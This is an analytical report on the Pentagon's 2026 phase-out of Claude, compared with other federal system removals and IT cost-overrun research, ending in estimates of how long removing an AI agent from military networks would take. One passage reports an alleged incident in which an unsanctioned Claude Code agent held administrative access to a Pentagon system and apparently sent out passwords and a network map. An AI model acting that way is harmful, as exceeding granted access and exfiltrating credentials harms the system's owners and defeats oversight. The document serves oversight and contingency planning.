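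| October 5 | The department says use has ended | Six days past |

The BBC reported in October that it was unclear why the department had missed its August date. Most of the delay came from restarting the clock, but the orders also moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force took seven weeks to turn Davies's second memo into its own order, which was less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent contractors a letter 82 days before the department's deadline, giving them until August 1 to report every use of Anthropic's products. Some had heard from the laboratory earlier.

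Civilian agencies moved much faster. The General Services Administration, which buys software for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform on February 27. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Department of Homeland Security leaders ordered firewall blocks. Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude and then, on March 2, told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives."

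Much of this work was blocking a website or closing accounts, but in Maven the military had built Claude into the steps of a job it did every day.

### Why changing the model was only part of the work

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." Palantir had an interest in reassuring its biggest customers, but the claim is plausible because its platform was designed to work with more than one company's models. However, the source was describing only the installation, and the department also had to get the new model to do the old one's work.

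Suppose an analyst has Claude read 300 field reports every night and turn each into a line giving a place, a time and a type of vehicle. A small program then plots the lines on a map. The analyst has spent months adjusting the instructions, and Claude reliably writes "unknown" when a report gives no time. A technician replaces Claude with another model in a few minutes. The new model leaves missing times blank, and the program skips any line with a blank. If one report in 20 lacks a time, 15 sightings disappear from the map each night without an error message. To find and fix the problem, someone has to run old reports through both models, compare the results and rewrite the instructions.

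Reuters' sources expected work of this kind on Maven, and one said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software after replacing Claude. Developers elsewhere in the department complained that they would lose the agents they had made. Some staff were delaying the change because they were still using Claude to create new workflows, and those workflows would have added to the work of removing it.

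Kahn was also concerned about the people using the software. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and operators learn by trial and error which answers to check. After a switch to a new model, they may keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. She expected the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, to be slightly higher at first. Staff with the most customized workflows would have the most to relearn.

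The replacement also had to be recertified. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security and has helped the military adopt chatbots, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months." The department says it finished the entire removal in a little over seven months.

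Saunders may have been thinking of replacing a complete system, whereas Maven stayed in place and the model inside it changed. The department had also begun looking for alternatives early. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of the ban, but the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems more than three months later, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). If all these models went through the normal approval process, it ran much faster than Saunders expected. The department may instead have shortened some checks, and Michael's public remarks didn't make clear which happened.

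Many of the people who had to carry out the order disagreed with it. One contractor told Reuters that career IT staff hated the move because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI." The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Others wanted to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. One official called the change wasteful but said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, work that Claude had been doing for them.

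Reuters gathered these accounts early in the phase-out from anonymous people who mostly liked Claude. The accounts are good evidence of resistance to the removal but weaker evidence of how much work the military lost.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth's announcement, and the military kept using Claude in the campaign. The war made any gap in service more dangerous because intelligence analysts supporting airstrikes, like planners at an air operations center, could not pause while their software changed. The department was therefore relying in combat on a product it had called an unacceptable risk. Officials apparently judged that removing Claude at once would be more dangerous than keeping it for several months. That judgment was easier to make because nobody had shown that Claude itself was behaving badly.

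### Claude inside contractors' software

Contractors had a harder time finding where they used Claude than the department did. A firm may not know that a program it uses sends requests to Claude, as with Kaspersky's hidden components. The research laboratory's letter covered all "products or services provided by Anthropic" and its affiliates.

Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that most vendors would find it very hard to certify that Anthropic was gone from their entire supply chain. He gave the example of open-source code that originated at the company, and expected a flurry of waiver requests. The department did not say in its October statement how many exemptions, if any, Davies had granted, and neither did Michael in his September remarks.

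It was also unclear whether the ban covered work that Claude had already done. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on products that contained "Anthropic-assisted work product." A contractor could delete Claude Code from all its computers and still deliver software that Claude Code had largely written. The code might be good, but anyone who considered Claude untrustworthy would want to examine it. Few companies had reason to keep a record of which lines an AI wrote.

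The legal basis for the part of the ban that covered contractors was also incomplete. Steptoe pointed out in October that the department had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it had to do to apply the exclusion broadly. The firm also thought the department might be exceeding its authority by barring Anthropic's products from some systems even when a company was not using them to carry out a contract.

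An incident that WIRED reported on October 29 suggests that an AI could also remain in use through a contractor's personal account. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* reports that a contractor working for Accenture allegedly connected a personal Claude Code account to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies used. The system was on the department's unclassified network. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months with administrative access, which allowed it to write and deploy software. It appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

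Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations to be without merit, but did not say whether it denied that the connection took place. It is unclear from the published account whether the two months fell before or after the ban. If the allegations are true, a review of the department's contracts and approved software would not have found the agent, because one worker had added it with their own account.

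### When Claude left Maven

On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the transition was complete and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago." He expected to finish by the end of the month, as Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported. Other accounts are hard to reconcile with his:

| Source | Account |
|---|---|
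| Tech Times, June 8 | The department was still testing replacements for Claude on classified systems |
| Michael, September 10 | Maven had moved "months ago," and about 90 percent of all the work had moved |
| The BBC's sources, October 5 | The Pentagon was using Claude until the previous week, including in operations against Iran |
| Department official, October 5 | The department had stopped using Anthropic's products |
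| Michael, November 20 | The department was not using Claude for "war activities" or "supply chain activities" |

The BBC's sources, contractors and former officials who knew how the military used AI, described Claude as built into Maven. Several said it was still widely used when the BBC asked the Pentagon for comment, though the report doesn't make clear whether all of the recent use was in Maven. Kahn, commenting in the same report, took the delay as evidence that Claude had been difficult to remove from Maven.

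Both sides could be partly right. Palantir might have changed Maven's main model in the early summer while some commands kept older workflows running, or while analysts used Claude through other classified tools. By Michael's own figure, 10 percent of the work still had to move, which could include the use the BBC's sources described. But if Claude was still doing important work inside Maven in late September, his statement was wrong. He had a reason to present the move as nearly complete because the appeals court was about to rule. Former officials and contractors may have been relying on old information.

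The percentage is also hard to interpret because Michael didn't say what he was counting. If the department was counting systems or users, the last 10 percent could have been the hardest to move, as the remaining accounts probably were in the IRS's CADE project.

In October, a spokesperson told MeriTalk, "The Department of War has ceased the use of Anthropic products." Michael gave a narrower answer in November, when a CNBC interviewer asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. His answer would be consistent with some use for other purposes.

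One possibility is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is particularly good at finding security flaws in software. News reports cited in Lin's ruling indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using it in the spring. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. The BBC's sources said Pentagon staff used it during the dispute. Officials had treated Mythos as separate from the ban, but none of this proves that the department was still using it after October 5.

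Neither Michael nor the October spokesperson gave a cost for the removal. The department has not released a list of the systems that contained Claude or an independent check that it has been removed from them, so the public has only the department's word. Carriers in the Huawei program, by contrast, had to certify their work and allow inspections.

### The policy of using several suppliers

Michael said in September that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, regardless of its view of Anthropic. He argued that any supplier might fall behind its competitors and that the leader in AI could change every month. He had been making a similar case since March, when he said he wanted several companies on the same terms because "I need redundancy." The department has since signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

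By September, Maven's users had tried several of the new models. Michael said that they liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, and that xAI's Grok was much faster than either. Months earlier, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models changed in the meantime, and neither Michael nor the contractor published test results. An official at the conference where Michael spoke said that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He attributed the difference mostly to GenAI.mil not having agents or access to his email.

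If one company withdraws or loses the department's trust, the policy lets staff move to a model that is already approved and that some of them know how to use. This saves time only if someone has already tested each important workflow on a second model. In the example of the field reports, an untested spare model would lose the same 15 sightings on the night of the change. Keeping spares ready costs money even when nothing goes wrong, and the department has not said how much of this testing it does.

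Even with several models, Maven depends on Palantir, whose engineers connect the models to the military's data. Army officials had worried about relying on the company's proprietary software years earlier, during the dispute over DCGS-A.

The department's choice of suppliers is also limited, because Hegseth ordered on January 9 that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. A company that insists on restrictions like Anthropic's therefore can't serve as the backup. According to Scientific American, OpenAI accepted the department's terms at first, then added limits on surveillance after a public backlash.

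## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

The Pentagon says it removed Claude in 220 days, while the IRS is still replacing a tax file that it first tried to modernize in the 1980s. Most of that gap comes from the job itself. In Maven, staff changed one model for another inside a platform that stayed in place, whereas the IRS has to reproduce decades of tax rules. Grouped by job, the main efforts in the seven cases compare like this:

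| Job | What was to go, and why | Planned time | Actual time | Cost | Fallback | Old system gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Two-digit years in federal software, because of the date fault | By January 1, 2000 | Nearly all vital systems ready in December 1999 | $8.7 billion, first estimated at $2.3 billion | Yes, by 1999 | No, agencies kept most systems |
| Swap | Floppy disks in a nuclear command network, because of age | By September 2017 | June 2019 | Unclear | Unclear | Disks yes, network no |
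| Swap | Kaspersky antivirus software, because of distrust | Start within 90 days, no end date | Nearly all agencies had searched in two months | Unclear, probably small | Yes, other antivirus software | Named products probably, hidden components unknown |
| Swap, with some extraction | Claude at the Pentagon, after a dispute over terms | Six months | 220 days | Undisclosed | Partial, with rival models still in testing | Yes, by the department's account |
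| Replacement | Huawei and ZTE equipment, because of distrust | One year from first payment | 42 percent of projects finished by June 2026 | $4.98 billion approved, first estimated at $1.84 billion | Usually the old equipment | In under half of projects |
| Replacement | IRS master file, because of age | By 2012, in the second attempt | Core engine in service in mid-2025 | Over $5 billion for three attempts | Yes, the old programs | No |
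| Replacement | Air Force logistics programs, because of age and duplication | By 2010 | Air Force cancelled it in 2012 | $1 billion spent | Yes, the old programs | No |
| Replacement | Air campaign planning software, because of age and security | Decision to deploy by January 2017 | One center switched in November 2022 | Over $500 million on a cancelled version | Yes, the old software | At one center, probably not at most |
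| Extraction | The agent.btz worm, a hostile program | None known | Nearly 14 months | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently |
| Extraction | Intruders who came in through SolarWinds | Seven months | Several agencies finished or nearly finished by then | Unclear | None for the disconnected monitoring tool | Probably, but nobody can prove it |

These times range from a few months to several decades, so an average of all ten would not represent any of them. The jobs also differ in what counts as success. The Year 2000 program succeeded while leaving nearly everything in place. Every effort that removed its target, or probably did, was a swap or an extraction. None of the four full replacements has completely retired its target.

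In the three software replacements, the old system was also the fallback. That kept aircraft flying and refunds going out when the new software was late. It probably made delay easier to accept, since nothing stopped working when officials missed a deadline.

### Which factors went with success

The results best fit the explanation that software with few interfaces is easier to remove. Antivirus software connects to little else on a network, and agencies dealt with Kaspersky's quickly. The Air Force's logistics suite was to have far more interfaces than the Army's and Navy's, which got further. Two cases don't fit. The new IRS engine had to reproduce the old one's output, so the connected systems needed few changes, but it still took nearly eight years after the agency gave up on automatic translation. The Pentagon's Year 2000 repairs touched thousands of connected systems and met the deadline,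 partly because windowing left the interfaces alone. The number of interfaces that people have to change therefore seems to matter more than the number that exist.

A fixed deadline backed by top officials helped most when nobody could move it. The Secretary of Defense could change how his department prepared for January 1, 2000, but not the date. Claude's deadline was less firm. The March 6 order called for removal "as soon as practical," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), but a second memo reset the deadline. Even so, the department finished within six weeks of its original date. The Huawei program is the main counterexample. Congress wrote a one-year limit into law, but the FCC was still granting extensions six years later. The Air Force's logistics suite also missed a legal deadline, and the Pentagon responded by restructuring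 the program again. Kaspersky's removal had no end date but went quickly.

The value of a complete inventory is less clear. Agencies could finish removing Kaspersky because they had ten product names to search for, while the Air Force never settled how many logistics programs it was replacing. But the IRS knew which programs it had to rewrite, down to the line count, and was still late. The Defense Department began its Year 2000 work without a full list and compiled one as it went. Lacking a list seems to do the most damage at the start, when officials set the budget, and at the end, when they have to show that the removal is complete, which the Pentagon has yet to do for Claude.

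An approved replacement saves time, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. The department was still testing rivals to Claude on classified systems more than three months into the phase-out. According to the BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a former senior defense official recalled concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools. Rural carriers could choose other makers' radios from the outset, but had to wait for parts and tower crews. The Air Force bought a finished commercial suite in 2005, but found that the software could not run a heavy maintenance depot.

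Users' wishes mattered less than one might expect. Staff at Al Udeid did get the new planning software they asked for, and became the first to run a center on it. But some Army analysts wanted Palantir's tools by the early 2010s, and the Army did not hire the company to adapt its products until 2018. Many Pentagon staff wanted to keep Claude and lost it anyway. Reluctant users can still undermine a removal, even when they don't stop it.

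Active resistance means that someone is working to defeat the removal, as an intruder does by hiding or coming back. Removal isn't guaranteed to succeed without it, as the IRS and the Air Force's logistics staff found. When someone does resist, officials may be unable to tell for certain whether the removal worked. The agencies hit through SolarWinds could reach only a degree of confidence that the intruders were gone, and telephone companies and the FBI disagreed about whether Salt Typhoon was still in the companies' networks. The worm is a partial exception, because the Pentagon apparently did clear it, but nobody has shown that it changed tactics to escape the cleanup. Kaspersky and Anthropic opposed their exclusion, but neither tried to keep its software secretly in place.

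Six factors that can each be present or absent make 64 combinations, so the table's ten efforts are too few to separate their effects. The swaps, for example, had both few interfaces and ready or nearly ready substitutes, and either might explain why they went faster. The counterexamples are more informative than the matches, because one late project with a complete inventory is enough to show that an inventory doesn't guarantee success.

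### What large samples of IT projects show

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, examined 1,471 IT projects, 92 percent of them at public agencies. The average project cost 27 percent more than its budget. One in six did much worse, and those projects had an average cost overrun of 200 percent and an average delay of almost 70 percent.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Overspend?*, reported on 1,355 public-sector projects with an average budget of $130 million. The typical project came in on budget and took 24 percent longer than planned. But 18 percent exceeded their budgets by more than 25 percent, and the median overrun in that group was 130 percent. If overruns followed the bell curve that many risk models assume, fewer than 1 percent of projects would finish more than 30 percent under budget or more than 25 percent over. Each additional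 year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk, which is a reason to take small steps, as Kessel Run did.

The largest of these samples with a full published analysis covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares actual with estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median project cost exactly what was estimated, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate, and 2.1 times in the public sector. The paper counts 495 projects that cost more than double the estimate. That is about 11 percent of those compared, but the paper gives the share as 26.5 percent, which fits if the base is only the projects that went over budget.

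Those extreme overruns follow a power law, a pattern in which very large values are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. Among the projects that cost more than double, the fitted share that cost more than *x* times the estimate is:

(x ÷ 2)^−1.3

For *x* = 4 this gives 2^−1.3 ≈ 0.41, so about four in ten of the projects that doubled their estimated cost would quadruple it, and one in 20 would cost more than 20 times the estimate. Overruns above tenfold were more common in the data than the formula predicts.

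Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspected that connections between components cause these extremes, and tested the idea with a simulation. They gave a project 300 components, each costing one unit, and connected about half of them to others. One component had 75 connections. In each run, a randomly chosen component went over budget, and the same overrun spread to every component connected to it, then on down the chain. After 5,000 runs, the project totals had a similar fat tail. This is only weak evidence that interfaces matter, because the simulation assumes that overruns spread in full. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on real projects.

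*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compares IT with 22 other types of project and concludes that IT has the fattest tail of cost overruns. Percival's blog summary, *When IT Projects Go Wild*, reports that only about 41 percent of the paper's 5,360 IT projects went over budget, a smaller share than for most other types. The 18 percent that overran by more than half had an average overrun of 453 percent. The paper classes IT as the only type with an infinite average overrun, which in practice means that the average keeps rising as researchers add projects, so planners can't rely on it. The actual average can't be infinite, since budgets run out.

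### What critics say about such samples

A few extreme values can shift the average of fat-tailed data. The worst overrun in the 2022 sample came from a small workflow project that had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. That project alone adds about 6 percentage points to the average overrun across all 4,677 projects. The median budget in the sample was $0.7 million, far below the budgets of the government replacements in the table. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues found similar tails for small, medium and large projects, so size alone doesn't explain the extremes.

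The sample probably makes IT projects look better than they are. Only 29 of the 367 companies approached agreed to share data, and companies that track their costs may also manage them better. The researchers left out terminated projects because organizations rarely record a final cost for them, so the Air Force's logistics suite and its 10.2 upgrade would both be missing. According to slides from Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, 10 to 20 percent of IT projects are never finished or bring clients little or no benefit. The 2012 sample may make projects look worse than they are, since it drew partly on GAO reports, and GAO has more reason to audit projects in trouble.

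An older and more famous set of figures shows how far selection can distort a result. In 1994 the Standish Group, a research firm, reported an average cost overrun of 189 percent. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, found three surveys from 1984 to 1992 that put it at 33 or 34 percent. They also noted that Standish had asked executives "to share failure stories." The firm would not explain its method to them, saying this would be like giving its business away. *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the firm's figures did not reflect what had happened in those projects.

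Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked Flyvbjerg's earlier work on transport projects, which blamed low estimates on optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. A reply, *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, defends that work and argues that researchers should measure every overrun from a consistent baseline and keep outliers in the data. The dispute bears only indirectly on the IT data, but the choice of baseline matters there too, as the two estimates of the Air Force logistics suite's cost growth showed.

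For their samples, Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected estimated and actual cost, schedule, effort and benefits, but not whether the organization switched anything off afterward. A project can finish on budget and leave the old system running beside the new one. The typical project's good record on cost is therefore weak evidence of how often agencies complete a removal.

### How fame distorts the seven cases

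Most of the seven cases are well documented because something went wrong or officials feared it would. Four have comparable cost estimates from two dates. The Year 2000 estimate grew 3.8 times and the Huawei estimate 2.7 times, while the estimates for the logistics suite and the 10.2 upgrade each grew by about a third when measured on the same basis. Two of the four more than doubled, compared with about one project in ten in the 2022 sample. The samples don't match perfectly, but the gap suggests that the famous cases overstate how often costs grow this much.

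GAO's lists show a milder version of the same effect, since agencies modernized a larger share of its long list than of the ten systems it called most critical. Easy removals may leave hardly any record. Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within days, which left little for an auditor to study.

For systems that people depend on heavily, however, the record tends to make removal look easier than it is, because agencies seldom try to remove them. Even the few vital systems that the Army planned to shut down during the Year 2000 program were probably among the easiest to do without.

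Selection also affects the comparison of factors. An inspector reviewing a failure will look for a missing inventory and often find one, but nobody investigates a quiet success whose inventory was just as poor. Accounts of successes tend to overlook risky decisions. Flyvbjerg and Budzier praise Emirates NBD, a bank that replaced its core system in 2009 only 7 percent late and 18 percent over its estimate, although a merger had doubled the size of the job. They credit its managers with keeping to the schedule, refusing additions and dividing the work into modules. But the bank also switched its branches, cash machines and online services all at once, which many planners would have called reckless if the project had failed.

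## How hard it would be to remove an AI from command, logistics and intelligence networks

The seven cases can support a rough estimate of how hard removal would be. Each resembles part of the job, but none required officials to remove an AI that planned operations itself and wrote software that other people relied on.

Suppose a military uses one AI agent on three networks. On the command network, it drafts operations plans and the daily orders for aircraft. On the logistics network, it forecasts what units will need and orders it. On the intelligence network, it ranks incoming reports, so it largely determines what analysts read. The agent has its own accounts, with permission to change data in 120 systems. Over several years, it has also created many programs, database entries and stock settings that staff use every day.

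Public accounts describe nothing this extensive in 2026. By Kahn's account, Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent. In July a task force was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents, but in September an official told Vincent that he could not build them on GenAI.mil, so access probably varied.

The department intends to go further. Its January 2026 AI strategy included a project to use agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution," according to Defense One (2026). The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that targeting doctrine approved in April describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The Pentagon also announced that it was building a network of AI agents for commanders. A Pentagon official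 told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders make every decision.

### What removal would involve on each network

The closest precedent for removing an AI from a command network is the Air Force's attempt to replace its air planning software, which took 15 years to reach one center. If officers switched off an AI planning agent, human planners would inherit several unfinished tasking orders without having worked out the dependencies themselves. They would have to check which tanker supports which fighters, and what the agent had assumed about weather or repairs, while crews flew the current order. Air wings and allies would also need orders in a format that their own software could read.

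Staff could first restore the functions that depend on critical systems, which made up about a third of the total in the Year 2000 exercises.

For logistics, the best guide is ECSS, the Air Force logistics suite. The Air Force could not describe its own supply methods well enough to replace the software that carried them out. Describing those methods would probably be even harder if an AI had been choosing them.

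Suppose a depot uses four fuel pumps a day and delivery takes 30 days. The agent sets the system to reorder when stock falls to 150, which covers the 120 pumps used during delivery and leaves 30 to spare. After the military removes the agent, the supplier's delivery time rises to 45 days and nobody changes the setting. The 150 pumps last 37.5 days, so the depot has none for about a week before the delivery arrives. Having stock on hand gives staff more time to react than planners have, but a military has many such settings, and the agent may not have recorded why it chose them.

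Claude's removal from Maven is the closest guide to removing an AI from an intelligence network, but only for replacing one model with another. Doing without a model would require many more people. Suppose that 10,000 reports arrive each night, an AI agent passes on 500, and an analyst can read 100 in a shift. Five analysts can read what the agent selects, but reading everything would take 100. Without the agent, those five could read only 5 percent of the reports and would need another way to choose them. They would also have to decide whether to go back through older reports that the agent ranked low and nobody read.

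### A formula for the time

A simple formula gives the number of months, T, until every affected system is back in approved service without the AI:

T = A + I + (N ÷ c) × r, with N ÷ c rounded up

- **A** is the months it takes for orders to reach the units that must act on them.
- **I** is the months needed for the inventory.
- **N** is the number of systems that need changes and recertification.
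- **c** is how many of them the military can recertify at once.
- **r** is the months that each recertification takes, including the changes and tests.

The number of rounds of recertification is the number of systems (N) divided by the number the military can recertify at once (c). Suppose that orders take two months, the inventory takes three, and the military can recertify 40 of the 120 systems at once. Recertification then takes three rounds. The total is 2 + 3 + 3 × 6 = 23 months if each round takes six months, and 41 months if each takes 12.

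N and c are assumptions because no published figure shows how many systems an AI of this kind would touch or how many the Pentagon could recertify together. There is slightly more evidence for r. One contractor quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) expected the work to take months, while Joe Saunders estimated 12 to 18 months for a replacement system. The IRS's tax engine took more than a year to get from parallel running to full service.

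T is the time until the work is finished, but officials could switch the AI off much earlier. If they did so on the first day, the networks would rely on fallbacks for all or most of those 23 or 41 months.

The number of rounds and the length of each matter most:

| Systems recertified at once | 2 months each | 6 months each | 12 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (six rounds) | 17 months | 41 months | 77 months |
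| 40 (three rounds) | 11 months | 23 months | 41 months |
| 120 (one round) | 7 months | 11 months | 17 months |

In the 41-month case, halving the recertification time saves 18 months. Either doubling the number of systems recertified at once or halving the total number of systems saves 12 months. Halving the time for both orders and inventory saves only two and a half months, although a poor inventory can add systems to the list later.

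Because the formula rounds up, a 121st system would require a fourth round and add a full year at the slower rate. In practice, staff could start on the next system as soon as they finished one, so the real increase would be smaller.

The Year 2000 program suggests that the assumption of 40 systems recertified at a time may be too pessimistic. The Defense Department certified 434 mission-critical systems in the six months to February 1999, more than ten times the assumed rate even if every recertification takes only six months. At the 1999 rate, the military could finish one round of all 120 systems in 11 months. But testers in the 1990s were looking for one well-understood fault, and auditors had found that some of the earlier certifications rested on little evidence. The true number for an AI removal could lie anywhere between 40 and the 1999 figure, so c, the number of systems recertified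 at a time, is probably the least certain input.

### Which settings reproduce the seven months of 2026

The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude took 220 days, or about seven months. If orders took two months and the inventory took three, two months were left for recertification. That was enough time for one two-month round, or for three rounds of about three weeks each.

No settings with a 12-month recertification fit the length of the phase-out, because a single round would have taken longer. The department may not have repeated approvals for most of the software around the model. That is plausible for Maven because the platform stayed in place.

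The formula also assumes that each step begins when the previous one ends, but in 2026 the steps overlapped. By Emil Michael's account, Maven had probably already moved by July, when the Air Force Research Laboratory was still asking contractors to list their uses of Claude. Overlap would leave more time for recertification, though still not 12 months. The match therefore shows that the formula can produce seven months, but it is weak evidence that the inputs are right.

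### Swapping in another model

In a swap, another company's model takes over the agent's accounts and instructions. The surrounding systems keep working, so two months is a reasonable guess for recertification, given what happened in 2026. If 40 systems were recertified at a time, the whole swap would take 11 months.

The assumed agent would still be harder to replace than Claude was, because it takes actions. Testers can compare two models' summaries of the same report, but to compare how two models order fuel pumps, they have to run both for several weeks and record the new model's orders without sending them. The military would pay for both models during that time.

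Staff skills matter less when one AI replaces another, because people still work with an AI. But they have to learn where the new model tends to go wrong, which was Kahn's concern about replacing Claude.

A war slows the replacement of an AI model but doesn't prevent it. Commanders can keep the old model running until the new one works, as they did with Claude during the campaign against Iran, and change one headquarters at a time. This gradual approach is safe only if they distrust the supplier or its terms more than the model's behavior. An official who suspects that an agent has been ordering the wrong parts on purpose has little reason to let it keep ordering parts for another 11 months.

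### Going back to older methods

If officials remove the agent without replacing it with another AI, they have to restore whatever did the work before it. This would require larger changes to connected systems than a swap would, so the worked example's range of 23 to 41 months applies.

That range depends on there being an older method to restore. The old software may no longer run on the military's computers, and its suppliers may have stopped fixing it. Backup equipment may fail too, as one command's unused radios did in the Year 2000 exercises.

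**Staff skills** fade through turnover even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose that a third of a headquarters' planners leave each year and their replacements learn only to work with the AI. The share who have ever built an order by hand after five years is:

(2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13

Only about one planner in eight could then teach the rest. The real share might be higher, since some newcomers would have learned the work elsewhere, but those with the skill would also be out of practice. Evidence from 2026 is mildly reassuring, because some Pentagon staff went back to Excel within about three weeks of the order to drop Claude. But they had used the AI for less than two years, so this is weak evidence about staff who have relied on one for ten years.

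Training can run alongside recertification, so removal takes as long as the slower of the two. If recertification took 11 months and training enough planners took 18, removal would take 18 months, and adding testing capacity wouldn't shorten it.

Removing an AI **during a war** would do the most damage at this level. A headquarters that went back to manual methods in a campaign like the one against Iran would have to consider fewer targets or check them less. Only its experienced planners could train the others, and they would be the busiest people there. Commanders would probably restore manual methods for a few essential tasks and keep the AI for the rest until the fighting slowed.

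### Removing an AI whose leftover output is suspect

Officials may also doubt the AI's past output, because it might have made the same mistake for years or someone might have tampered with it. Switching it off would then prevent new errors but would not correct the old ones.

The agent's accounts are the easiest part to remove. Staff would cancel them, along with every password the agent could read, and otherwise follow much the same steps that agencies used to evict the SolarWinds intruders. The agent's output is harder to contain because people and programs have copied it. Suppose the 120 systems pass data or code to another 180. If all 300 need checking and the inventory takes six months instead of three, the military would need eight rounds of recertification. In total, the work would take 56 months if each round lasts six months, and 104 months, or more than eight and a half years,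 if each lasts 12.

Few commanders would wait that long. They could start with the 100 critical systems, which would take 26 to 44 months under the same assumptions. The military would have to isolate the other 200 or accept the risk of using them unchecked.

**Code** is probably the easiest output to examine. If the agent wrote two million lines and a reviewer can read 200 lines an hour, reading all of it once would take 10,000 hours, or about three months for a team of 20. But a quick reading mostly finds ordinary mistakes and could miss a disguised flaw. Rewriting the code would be much slower. The IRS needed about four years to convert the first 168,000 lines of its tax engine. At that pace, one team would take nearly 50 years to rewrite two million lines, although most military code is surely easier to work with than tax rules in assembly language.

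**Data** is harder to check, since nobody can tell from a database entry whether it is true. Staff could check a random sample against original records. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains no errors at all is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Checking 3,000 entries lowers that chance to about 5 percent. The calculation assumes that the errors are scattered at random and that a checker would recognize one. It works for errors in part numbers, but much less well for mistaken judgments that a source is unreliable. Staff could instead restore a backup from before the AI was installed, which would be clean but years out of date.

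The agent's contributions to plans and reports may be the hardest to trace. An analyst may read the agent's summary in March and base her own report on it in June. By September, someone else may be quoting her report without knowing that an AI was involved.

A recent Pentagon rule should help with code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the rule, which took effect on September 8, 2026. Software teams must record the models and versions they used to write or test a program, and any significant datasets. The record goes with the program's other security documents and works much like a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. The rule also treats AI-written code as unverified until it has been reviewed, and a person must approve AI-written changes to functions that affect security or safety.

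An official who stopped trusting a model could use these records to find the programs it had helped to write, which would shorten the inventory. The records would not show who had relied on an AI's forecast or summary, because the rule covers software. The rule also came too late for code that staff had already written with Claude Code. Depending on how teams keep them, the records may identify a program without showing which lines the AI wrote.

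**Lost staff skills** are a bigger problem when the agent's output is suspect, because the military needs experienced people both to take over its work and to judge whether its past work was sound. A planner who has never built an order by hand is unlikely to notice that an old plan kept too little fuel in reserve.

**An ongoing war** would probably force commanders to use some output that nobody had checked. They could lower the risk by freezing the agent's settings, so that no program could change them without a person's approval. But frozen settings go out of date, as the depot's reorder level did.

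### A rough range for the cost

The Pentagon has not published what it spent to remove Claude, and Saunders would say only that replacing the model was a "substantial cost." The Year 2000 program offers a firmer starting point. The Defense Department spent about $3.6 billion on it, but the cost per system depends on which systems that money paid for:

- Spread over all 28,000 or so systems, it comes to about $130,000 each.
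- If all of it had gone to the 2,107 mission-critical systems, it would come to $1.7 million each.
- A middle figure of about $0.5 million assumes that the money went mainly to some 7,600 systems.

Consumer prices have roughly doubled since the late 1990s, so changing 120 systems would cost about $30 million in today's money at the low figure, $120 million at the middle one and $400 million at the high one.

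This figure may be too low, because programmers in the 1990s often left interfaces alone, which made the work cheaper than a removal would be, and because the total leaves out other projects that the department postponed. It may also be too high, because the money also bought new equipment and paid for large exercises. An average also hides the difference between a minor office program and a network that warns of missile attacks.

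The Year 2000 figures don't include the cost of doing a system's work by hand, because the systems stayed in use. If officials removed the agent and needed 1,000 more people at $150,000 a year each, the payroll would rise by $12.5 million a month, or about $290 million over 23 months. That is more than the middle estimate for changing the software. The figure of 1,000 people is a guess, but the cost would grow with every month of delay.

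The times below apply the formula to each level, first with 40 systems at a time and then with all of them at once. The costs use the low and high figures per system and the times for 40 at once. They include the extra staff for the two levels without a replacement AI:

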